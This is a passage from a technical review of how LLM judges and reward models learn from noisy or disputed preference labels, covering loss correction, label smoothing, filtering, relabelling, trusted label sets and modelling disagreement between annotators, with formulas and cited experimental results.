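The loss with 25% random grades is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. When the researchers instead moved grades up or down by one step, which never reverses a preference, RewardBench scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846. The decline with 50% random grades is clearer. With 75% random grades, scores fell most on harder chat comparisons, from 0.728 to 0.548, while scores on safety comparisons fell from 0.897 to 0.743.

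*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons for training much smaller reward models. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the large model's preference, and each label stayed fixed. The small models then selected responses, and the large model scored their quality. Quality still rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, the share of variation explained by this curve fell only from 99.2% to 95.1%.

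This shows that more data can keep helping even when a third of the labels are wrong. The errors may still have lowered performance overall, since a curve can keep the same shape at a lower level. The noise was also relatively mild. Errors were most likely where the large model gave two responses similar scores, so many of them favoured a response that was only slightly worse. Each small model saw each comparison only once, so it had little chance to memorise mistakes.

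None of these reward models trained on text they had written themselves. Their results show how well reward models learn preferences despite wrong labels, but not how mistakes spread through a judge's reasoning.

### How much applies to a judge?

The high tolerance for wrong labels reported in mathematics doesn't apply to a judge, because a judge chooses between only two verdicts. When a mathematics label is wrong, most of the model's other wrong answers still don't match it and correctly get no reward, but when a preference label is wrong, every wrong verdict matches it and is rewarded.

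*Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which a model's most common answer to each problem served as the training label. That answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and were still marked wrong. When a judge chooses between two responses, a wrong label makes every reward on that pair wrong, so 37% correct labels would mean 37% correct rewards.

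The same difference affects how often a wrong label influences training. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a mathematics problem 2% of the time. If that answer is used as the label, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of eight attempts will match it. If a judge is right 75% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one of its eight attempts will match a wrong preference label.

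A simple calculation puts both cases on one scale. Suppose a share ε of labels are wrong, and a share w of the model's wrong answers match the wrong label when there is one. Right answers earn a reward with probability 1 − ε, and wrong answers earn one with probability εw. Youden's index, which must be positive for training to favour right answers, is therefore

$$J = 1 - \varepsilon - \varepsilon w$$

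For a judge, w is 1, which gives the earlier 1 − 2ε.

| Labels wrong | Rarely matched mistake (w = 0.05) | Common mistake (w = 0.3) | Judge (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.40 |

With 70% wrong labels, a mathematics model can still receive a weak signal in the right direction, which fits Rahman and colleagues' results for Qwen, whereas a judge would learn to prefer the worse response. At 10%, the two cases are much more similar, so findings from mathematics are more useful for judges at low error rates. The calculation assumes that the model treats similar problems alike, and it leaves out other effects of training, such as learning the required answer format. Those effects may explain why Zhu and Kang's model could improve slightly even with every label wrong.

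The value of w can also rise during training. If training repeatedly rewards a model for one mistake, more of its wrong answers will contain that mistake, and the mathematics task will become more like a choice between two answers.

Many judges reach verdicts that their reasoning doesn't support, which may also make them vulnerable to wrong labels. Llama, whose reasoning often failed to support its answers, learned wrong labels easily. No one has tested whether these judges learn wrong preference labels faster, but Rahman and colleagues' results make it plausible.

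In one respect, a judge is better protected from wrong labels than Zhu and Kang's model, whose wrong labels were the wrong answers it gave most often. Human errors usually match the judge's own errors less closely. A judge that is right 75% of the time initially earns a reward on 75% of traces when the label is right and on 25% when it is wrong, so random wrong labels produce fewer rewards at first than correct ones. That protection disappears where annotators and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

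## Which methods for learning from noisy labels work in a filtering loop?

The methods best suited to a filtering loop remove or change doubtful labels before the filter uses them. Methods that keep every label and correct the training loss for the expected error rate can help under DPO, but GRPO cancels the correction and plain filtering can't apply it. Finding a bias that annotators share requires a set of independently checked pairs.

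Researchers have tested most of these methods on reward models that write no reasoning, or on language models trained directly on preferred responses. The figures for judges below are therefore calculations based on the same simple assumptions as the one-round formulas.

Any correction has to improve on ordinary training, which already tolerates many random errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model trained on well-separated types of example will misorder almost no new pairs if the flip rate satisfies

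$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

N is the number of training examples, and γ measures how tightly the model's internal representations cluster within each type. The O notation omits a constant. As N grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches 50%. The proof covers DPO and several related losses but assumes training stops early, before the loss has fallen far. Corrections should therefore help most when data is scarce, when the responses are hard to tell apart, or when training runs long enough for the model to memorise labels.

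### Correcting the reward

Loss correction adjusts the training signal so that errors cancel out on average. Natarajan and colleagues set out the general approach in 2013. For a judge, suppose that a matching trace earns u and a non-matching trace earns v. A right verdict matches the label with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong verdict matches it with probability ε. Right verdicts should earn 1 on average and wrong verdicts 0:

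$$(1-\varepsilon)u + \varepsilon v = 1, \qquad \varepsilon u + (1-\varepsilon)v = 0$$

Solving these equations gives u = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and v = −ε/(1 − 2ε). If r is the usual reward of 1 or 0, both results fit one formula:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If 20% of labels are wrong, a match scores 1.33 and a mismatch scores −0.33. In the earlier example of 100 traces, the 75 right verdicts include 60 matches and 15 mismatches, so their scores add up to 80 − 5 = 75. The 25 wrong verdicts include five matches and 20 mismatches, so their scores add up to zero.

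Label errors cancel only on average across pairs. On a mislabelled pair, a wrong verdict still scores 1.33 and a right one scores −0.33. The correction also amplifies chance variation more as the flip rate rises. At 40%, a verdict that matches the label scores 3 and one that doesn't scores −2, so an unlucky mix of errors in a small dataset can push the judge far in the wrong direction.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

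GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which undoes both parts of the correction. Subtracting ε from every reward lowers the mean by ε, and dividing by 1 − 2ε divides the standard deviation by the same factor. In the earlier example, where six of eight traces matched the label, the standardised rewards were +0.58 and −1.73. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.72, and standardising them gives the same two values.

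Any correction that still gives the higher reward to traces matching the label has the same problem. Traces on one pair can earn only two different rewards, so the standardised values don't change. Using a different error rate for each pair doesn't help, because every trace in a group belongs to the same pair. To affect GRPO, a method has to drop the pair, change the weight of its whole group after standardisation, or reverse its label.

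In versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies each pair's influence by 1/(1 − 2ε). With a single flip rate of 20%, this is like raising the learning rate by two-thirds. If flip rates differ between pairs, a pair whose label has a 35% chance of being wrong gets a multiplier of 3.33, and a pair with a 5% chance gets 1.11. The least reliable labels therefore gain the most influence. This keeps the average correct, because label errors weaken the signal from unreliable pairs, but a developer trying to limit the damage from bad labels would give those pairs less influence.

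A noise correction also brought no reliable gain in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, where half the answers were wrong.

### Why a filter can't use negative weights

To apply the correction in supervised fine-tuning, developers would have to give matching traces a weight of 1.33 and rejected traces a weight of −0.33, which lowers the probability of the rejected traces. In principle, this would reproduce a filter with perfect labels on average. But the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the rejected text less likely, whether or not the judge improves.

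If developers avoid this problem by dropping the negative weights, every remaining trace has the same weight of 1.33, so the method becomes ordinary filtering with a slightly higher learning rate.

### Corrected losses for DPO

DPO already lowers the probability of one trace relative to another, so it can accommodate a correction. Let Δ be the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. It measures how far training has favoured the matching trace over the non-matching one since the reference copy, and ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(Δ). Robust DPO applies the correction above to this loss:

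$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* takes a different route. Its loss, unbiased DPO, mixes the expected flips into the model's prediction before comparing that prediction with the recorded label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

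Label smoothing is an older and simpler method that treats each label as only partly certain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of each loss measures how strongly one contrast pulls the judge towards the labelled verdict. The table assumes a flip rate of 20%. A Δ of −4 means training has already moved the judge strongly against the label, and a Δ of 4 means strongly towards it.

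| Loss | Strength of the pull | Δ = −4 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | σ(−Δ) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−Δ) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Label smoothing | σ(−Δ) − ε | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Unbiased DPO | e^Δ/(e^Δ + a) − e^Δ/(e^Δ + 1) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Robust DPO adds a constant to the standard DPO gradient weight for each pair, so it trains the judge harder towards every label, including the wrong ones. It works only if opposing labels on similar pairs balance this extra weight. If the judge can memorise individual pairs, robust DPO increases the damage from wrong labels.

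Unbiased DPO almost ignores a label once the judge has moved strongly against it. This suits fixed label errors better, because correct labels on similar pairs can move the judge first and weaken the wrong label's pull. But Δ measures how far the judge has moved from its reference copy. If developers replace that copy at the start of each round, Δ returns to zero and each wrong label regains its full pull of 0.30.

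The researchers trained language models on human preferences between responses in two datasets, HH (conversations) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They first flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained version of a three-billion-parameter Llama model won. The methods in the table include IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss and has no setting for the flip rate.

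| Loss | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

With 40% of labels flipped, unbiased DPO beat ordinary DPO by 15.8 points on HH and 21.1 on TL;DR. Part of this gain has little to do with correcting noise. On TL;DR without added flips, IPO, which has no noise correction, did as well as the corrected losses and 14 points better than ordinary DPO, so ordinary DPO may have been a weak baseline there. The drop in performance as flips increase is better evidence that correction helps. Between 0% and 40% flips on TL;DR, ordinary DPO lost 16 points and IPO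 17, while the two corrected losses lost about nine each.

Developers rarely know the true flip rate, but unbiased DPO provably still finds the right answer if the assumed rate is too high, as long as the assumed rate is below 50%. This also holds when the flip rate varies between pairs, provided that the assumed rate is at least as high as the worst pair's rate. The guarantee doesn't cover a shared bias that makes 60% of labels wrong on some type of pair.

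The guarantee also assumes that one response is truly better. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, ordinary training on a recurring type of pair settles at 70% confidence. Unbiased DPO settles at 83% if the assumed flip rate is 20%, and at 100% if it is 40%. Assuming a high flip rate as a precaution therefore protects against label mistakes but also erases real disagreement between people.

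### Does label smoothing help?

Label smoothing limits the judge's confidence but does not correct the average effect of label errors. With smoothing set for a 20% flip rate, the gradient from a label is zero when the judge is 80% confident in the labelled verdict. This stops the judge from becoming certain of a wrong verdict on a pair it has memorised. Across similar pairs, smoothing lowers confidence further than the label errors already have. If 80% of labels favour the better response, ordinary training settles at 80% confidence in that response, and training with smoothing settles at 68% (0.8² + 0.2²).

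Smoothing doesn't change the direction of the preference, which may explain why it made so little difference in the experiments. With UltraFeedback's labels and eight-billion-parameter models, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Llama won 63.1% of comparisons with smoothing and 65.4% with ordinary DPO, while Qwen won 55.1% with smoothing and 56.3% with ordinary DPO.

Label smoothing fits a filter even less well. Training could give matching traces a weight of 0.8 and rejected traces a weight of 0.2. In the example of 100 traces, this would raise wrong verdicts' share of the training weight from 7.7% under the ordinary filter to 13.6%, because most rejected traces have wrong verdicts. Smoothing only the final letter would sometimes teach the judge to argue for A and then choose B, which would weaken the link between its reasoning and its verdict. Under GRPO, smoothing changes the rewards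 from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.2, but standardising the rewards removes the change.

### Dropping labels that look implausible

Sample selection removes suspect pairs entirely, so it works with any training method. SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues developed, looks for labels that conflict with predictions for similar text. It gives every possible match between a recorded label i and a prediction j a cost:

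$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

The first term is the distance between numerical representations of the two texts, and the second is the mismatch between the label r_i and the prediction for the other text. An algorithm then matches a chosen share of the labels to predictions so that the combined total of these terms is as small as possible. If a response is labelled "good" but its close neighbours are all predicted to be bad, any match for that label would add a lot to the total, so the algorithm leaves the label out and the model doesn't train on that response.

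The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured R², the share of variation in the original test labels that a model's scores explained. Their denoising method raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest competing method reached 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752 on the same datasets, so using a good denoising method mattered much more than which one was used.

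These tests suit the method because artificially flipped labels tend to contradict the labels of similar examples. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a real preference pattern. They also rely on Cleanlab's rough estimate of the noise to decide how much data to drop.

The natural way to apply this method to a judge is to use the judge's own votes. Suppose the judge writes eight traces per pair, and developers drop the pair if fewer than four match the label. The table shows the share of wrong labels before and after this filtering. It also shows a more aggressive rule, which keeps every pair but reverses the label if at most one trace matches. The easy and hard pairs are from the earlier example. The last row describes a judge with a bias, such as one toward longer answers, on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

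| Type of pair | Judge's accuracy | Wrong labels at first | After dropping | After reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 5% | Almost none | 0.3% |
| Hard | 55% | 35% | 28% | 34% |
| Judge is biased | 20% | 10% | 66% | 55% |

Both rules clean easy pairs very well. On hard pairs, where most of the errors are, dropping helps a little, but about half of the labels it removes are correct. On pairs where the judge is biased, dropping removes 94% of the correct labels and keeps nearly all the wrong ones. The human labels it discards as noise could have corrected the judge's preference for long answers. Without them, the next round trains on labels that mostly agree with the bias.

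When a judge drops the labels it disagrees with, its agreement with the remaining labels always rises, so that rise can't show whether the cleaning helped. It would be safer to filter the labels with a separately trained model that has different biases.

### Changing labels instead of dropping them

Relabelling keeps the pair and changes its label. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used it for models that score each step of a mathematical solution. A program had labelled each step by sampling eight continuations from it and marking the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. Such a label is wrong when a later step repairs a wrong step, or when every continuation from a correct step fails.

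The researchers cleaned the labels in two stages. First, a language model looked for continuations that reached the right answer only by revising the step in question, and those no longer counted in the step's favour. Then they trained a scoring model and compared its score for each step with the label:

$$\tilde y^{(k+1)} = \begin{cases} r^{(k)} & \text{if } |r^{(k)}-\tilde y^{(k)}| > \delta\\ \tilde y^{(k)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

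Here ỹ is the current label, r is the model's score and k is the round. If the label and score differ by more than the threshold δ, the score replaces the label. The researchers retrained the model and repeated the process for three rounds, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

The scoring model's average F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after relabelling. Xie and colleagues justify the replacement rule by arguing that few errors remain after the first stage, so when a prediction and a label differ strongly, the label is more likely to be wrong. That assumption is doubtful, because in their own check on a test set with human labels, the cleaned labels from the same combination of models were only 69% accurate. The method still worked, perhaps because many of the errors were scattered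 and the model could learn the correct pattern from other steps.

A judge that relabels pairs in this way gradually replaces human preferences with its own votes. By the last round, a threshold of 0.1 leaves a label unchanged only if the judge is at least 90% confident in it. As the table above shows, the outcome depends on whether the judge or the label is more reliable on the pairs where they disagree.

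Asking people to approve each change reduces that risk. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested this on datasets of example answers, many of them faulty. Each round had five steps:

1. Split the dataset in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen.
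3. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace answers where the annotator prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset in most experiments.
5. Train a fresh model on the updated dataset.

Splitting the data matters because a model trained on a faulty answer is likely to repeat it.

In most tests, a small language model served as the annotator and supplied the faulty answers. Over several rounds, refinement beat DPO on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, while DPO improved the model little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that when comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a high β to stop the model from learning the annotator's mistakes, but a high β also prevents the large changes needed to undo the faulty answers it learned earlier.

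Human workers produced a similar result. They had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. In both rounds, they preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time. For example, one worker had described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

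Performance fell when the researchers replaced answers without asking an annotator, possibly because they replaced a fixed share of the answers regardless of quality. Xie and colleagues, whose method succeeded, changed only labels that the model strongly contradicted.

Judges could use the same design. Two judges would each train on half of the pairs and review the other half, and a person would recheck pairs where the judge rejects the label. According to Ye and colleagues, refinement improves the data as long as the annotator chooses correctly more than half the time. Here, the annotator would have to meet that condition on the flagged pairs, which are harder than average. A second look would help on hard pairs where annotators independently err 35% of the time, but it would add errors where a shared bias misleads 60% of them.

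### How much does a small trusted set help?

A trusted set is a small part of the data with carefully checked labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use one to estimate how likely each individual label is to be wrong. Their method works in two stages. A small network predicts two error rates for each example: μ, the chance that a truly good response has a bad label, and ν, the chance of the reverse. These rates convert each recorded label into an estimate of the true one:

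$$\hat r^{*} = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If both rates equal ε, this is the corrected reward from earlier. Training adjusts the network until the converted labels follow the same pattern as the trusted labels on similar text. The estimated rates then correct the loss used to train the reward model.

The researchers reserved 5% of the training data as the trusted set and flipped labels in the rest at rates that varied across responses. The table gives R² on the original test labels and includes two weakened versions of the method.

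| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, without trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with flips mixed into the prediction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A correction that used one error rate for all examples did worse than dropping suspect examples. Most of CleanRM's advantage came from estimating a separate error rate for each example. CleanRM also still performed well with fewer trusted labels across a range of average flip rates. With 20% of labels flipped and a fifth of the trusted examples, its R² on UltraFeedback stayed above 0.47.

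The correction in the fourth row is the same kind as in unbiased DPO, and it did worse than the kind in robust DPO. In *Unbiased Alignment*, however, unbiased DPO mostly did better, so the best form of correction seems to depend on the model and the data.

Pan and colleagues then used their reward models to train language models with GRPO. On FFT, a test of resistance to toxic requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.287 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.515 with CleanRM. The correction had already changed which responses the reward model scored higher, so GRPO didn't cancel it. Judge developers could similarly train a corrected reward model and use it to check labels before the loop begins.

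However, the trusted labels in these experiments were the original ones, before the researchers flipped any. If the original annotators favoured long answers, the trusted labels had the same bias. Trusted labels can reveal such a bias only if they come from people who don't share it, such as experts with more time and clear instructions.

The number of pairs to check depends on the purpose. If 20% of labels are wrong, checking 400 random pairs gives the overall flip rate to within about four percentage points. Measuring 20 types of pair with the same precision would take about 8,000. A developer who suspects a particular bias can save effort by checking only the pairs it would affect, such as those where the preferred response is much longer. If more than half of those labels are wrong, they need replacing.

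Trusted pairs can also make a group of imperfect judges useful for finding errors. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used pairs with known answers to compare keeping only the most accurate judges with keeping them all and learning a weight for each judge's vote. If judges make independent mistakes, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. The second judge is just as informative because the negative weight reverses its votes, making them right 70% of the time.

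On four benchmarks, using every judge gave better probability estimates than using the top five. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 reward models roughly halved the average log loss, from 0.013 to 0.006. Those losses are surprisingly low for a benchmark of hard pairs, since 0.006 corresponds to giving the right response a probability of about 99.4%. The theory therefore supports the approach more firmly than the size of the gain does. Li also used half of each benchmark for calibration, far more than most developers could check.

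In a filtering loop, such a panel could estimate the probability that each label is wrong, and developers could drop or review the labels with the highest estimates. The judge in training would then have only one vote among many on whether to keep a label that contradicts its verdict.

### Which errors can each method handle?

| Method | Random slips | Errors on hard pairs | Bias shared by annotators | Real disagreement |
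|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Helps under DPO, no effect under standard GRPO | Helps under DPO if error rates stay below 50% | Fails | Can exaggerate the majority |
| Label smoothing | Limits overconfidence | Limits overconfidence | Fails | Keeps some doubt, but not the true split |
| Dropping labels | Works well on easy pairs | Removes many correct labels too | Fails, and can protect the judge's own biases | Tends to remove minority choices |
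| Relabelling | Works well on easy pairs | Needs a reliable second opinion | Fails if reviewers share the bias | Tends to replace minority choices |
| Trusted set | Measures the flip rate | Works with enough checked pairs | Works if the checkers don't share the bias | Needs several votes per pair |

Random labeling errors on easy pairs are the simplest to correct, but they also do the least harm, because correct labels already outweigh most of them in ordinary training. To correct the more damaging errors, developers need information from outside the loop.

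The last column has a different problem. Im and Li distinguish mislabelled pairs from uncertain ones, where the chance of each label depends on how much better one response is. Their model covers annotators who hesitate between similar answers and sometimes choose wrongly, but it still assumes a single true ranking, so it can't represent two groups who want different things. A method built to remove errors counts the smaller group's labels as errors.

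## What should a judge learn from pairs on which people disagree?

When informed people disagree about a pair, the label filter still keeps reasoning for one side and rejects reasoning for the other. Whether the minority's reasoning reaches the training data depends on how developers record the votes and how many traces they keep.

### One pair, five votes

One MultiPref pair compares a long and a short answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Suppose three of five annotators prefer the short answer and two prefer the long one. A judge writes eight traces. Two favor the short answer because it gets to the point, and six favor the long one because it helps an undecided buyer choose.

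If developers reduce the votes to a majority label, the filter rejects all six traces for the long answer, even though two of the five annotators preferred it. If they instead apply each annotator's label separately, traces for both answers can pass the filter, but not always in proportion to the votes.

| Training method | One majority label | Five separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, every match kept | Two traces for short | Six for short, 12 for long |
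| Supervised, one match kept per label | One trace for short | Three for short, two for long |
| DPO, one contrast per label | One contrast favouring short | Three favouring short, two favouring long |
| GRPO, one update per label | One push towards short | Three pushes towards short, two equal pushes towards long |

When developers keep every trace whose verdict matches a label, the judge's existing tendencies affect the mix of traces more than the vote does, and the minority's answer supplies two-thirds of them. Over further rounds the mix drifts towards the majority, as the 60/40 recurrence predicts. Keeping one matching trace per label reproduces the 3–2 split, but only if the judge still writes traces for both sides. DPO starts with the right proportions but can overshoot them, and GRPO's net update always favours the majority.

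Under GRPO, averaging the votes doesn't help, because standardising the rewards turns 0.6 and 0.4 into the same values as 1 and 0. A pair with a 3–2 vote would therefore carry as much weight in training as a unanimous one.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared ways of training image classifiers when each item has several human labels. They measured how poorly each classifier predicted the distribution of those labels, so lower scores are better. Training on the share of votes each label received scored 0.510, and training on one annotator's label, redrawn on each pass through the data, scored 0.505. Training on the majority label scored 0.728, although its accuracy was only about one percentage point lower.

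Holding each drawn label fixed for 50 passes worsened the score to 0.669. A preference dataset with one vote per pair, reused in every round, resembles this setup. Developers who have several votes per pair could use a different one each round. But the classifiers wrote no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would keep producing arguments for both sides.

### Do reward models give weaker scores on divided pairs?

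Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they don't. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this, using models based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was still 1.34 points.

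On MultiPref, training a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label lowered its average confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed, but did not make it better at distinguishing those pairs from ones where they disagreed.

The researchers measured that ability with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher "divided" score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between a pair's two rewards as a sign of division. These models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

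Zhang and colleagues then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the rewards of responses A and B follows

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, which the researchers set higher when more annotators called the pair a tie. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share in each band to the annotators' votes.

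Modeling how much the difference between two responses varies across people, as well as its average, separates indifference from conflict. Suppose two pairs both have an average difference of zero. An ordinary reward model would score both zero. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call the pair a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts only 20% ties, with 23% of people significantly preferring each response.

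On MultiPref, this method raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615 without reducing accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating reached 0.648, compared with at most 0.489 for ordinary models, but its accuracy was about two points lower. These gains are useful, but a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks a divided pair below an agreed one 38% of the time.

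Part of the difficulty may be that the text alone doesn't show how much people will disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variation, and its models often underestimated opposition on the most polarised items. A normal distribution also can't represent two opposed camps, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) removes that restriction, and its predictions more often had several peaks when human ratings conflicted more.

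Judges that write out their comparisons can declare a tie, but they rarely use that option to mark disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. A model trained on such verdicts would learn a single policy on refusals and ambiguity, although people were divided about both.

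### Does reasoning help predict a split?

Reasoning can help a model predict disagreement, but training on problems with one right answer seems to make the predictions worse. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators would choose each label. Their five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and the preferences in HelpSteer2. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning.

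On items where people were sharply divided, the R1 models predicted the split better in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70%. Forcing the R1 models to think longer made no significant difference on these items. In the 40 examples the researchers read, the R1 model's reasoning was usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, whereas the ordinary model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account.

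Even the better predictions were poor. When the prompt included no examples, the ordinary models missed the true share on HelpSteer2's divided pairs by an average of 20 percentage points with reasoning and 27 without. Always answering "50%" would have missed by at most 17 points, because the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes on these pairs.

In 98% of comparisons on items where people disagreed, asking a judge for a percentage also worked better than sampling ten verdicts and counting them. A judge's vote count is therefore a poor predictor of how people would split.

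Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, help explain why reasoning has a limited effect. They tested seven reasoning models on questions that 100 people had each answered, and compared the probabilities the models gave each answer before and after reasoning. In 19 of 21 comparisons, reasoning brought those probabilities closer to the shares of people who chose each answer.

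Each model then read reasoning written by the others. On a task with two options, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 15% of the variation in how closely the models' probabilities matched people's answers. Most of the other 85% depended on which model read the text. If judges behave similarly, filtering their traces will change which response they choose more than how well their probabilities reflect the people who chose the other one. The comparison is incomplete because a judge's verdicts also vary from one sampled trace to the next.

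*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the spread of human answers, found no meaningful benefit from extra reasoning. It also compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. That training improved predictions on questions where people agreed and worsened them on questions where people were most divided. The effect changed from positive to negative at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76/24 on a two-way question. A 60/40 pair is well inside the range where the training hurt.

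*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on reward design. Lu, Ji and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models to detect sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, using datasets with several votes per item. Their full method, DPUA, asks the model for a label, a rationale and a confidence score. It rewards confidence close to the share of people who chose that label, and rationales that mention why people might disagree. The table shows averages across the three tasks, and "error" is the average distance between the model's confidence and the human share.

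| Training | Qwen accuracy | Qwen error | Llama accuracy | Llama error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, majority labels | 82.9% | 0.219 | 83.5% | 0.247 |
| GRPO, majority labels | 83.6% | 0.223 | 84.1% | 0.237 |
| Supervised, with rationales and confidence | 82.3% | 0.162 | 82.0% | 0.154 |
| DPUA | 84.3% | 0.151 | 84.7% | 0.142 |

Rewarding agreement with the majority improved accuracy slightly and had mixed effects on the error. Most of the improvement in predicting the split came from adding rationales and confidence to supervised training. This lowered accuracy somewhat, but the full method recovered the loss. A few published results are identical for the two models to four decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake, so small differences deserve little weight. The results still show that, on these tasks, a model could learn the human split without getting worse at predicting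 the majority.

### Does self-training make models overconfident?

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, measured how three rounds of STaR on competition mathematics affected calibration. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. They then grouped answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

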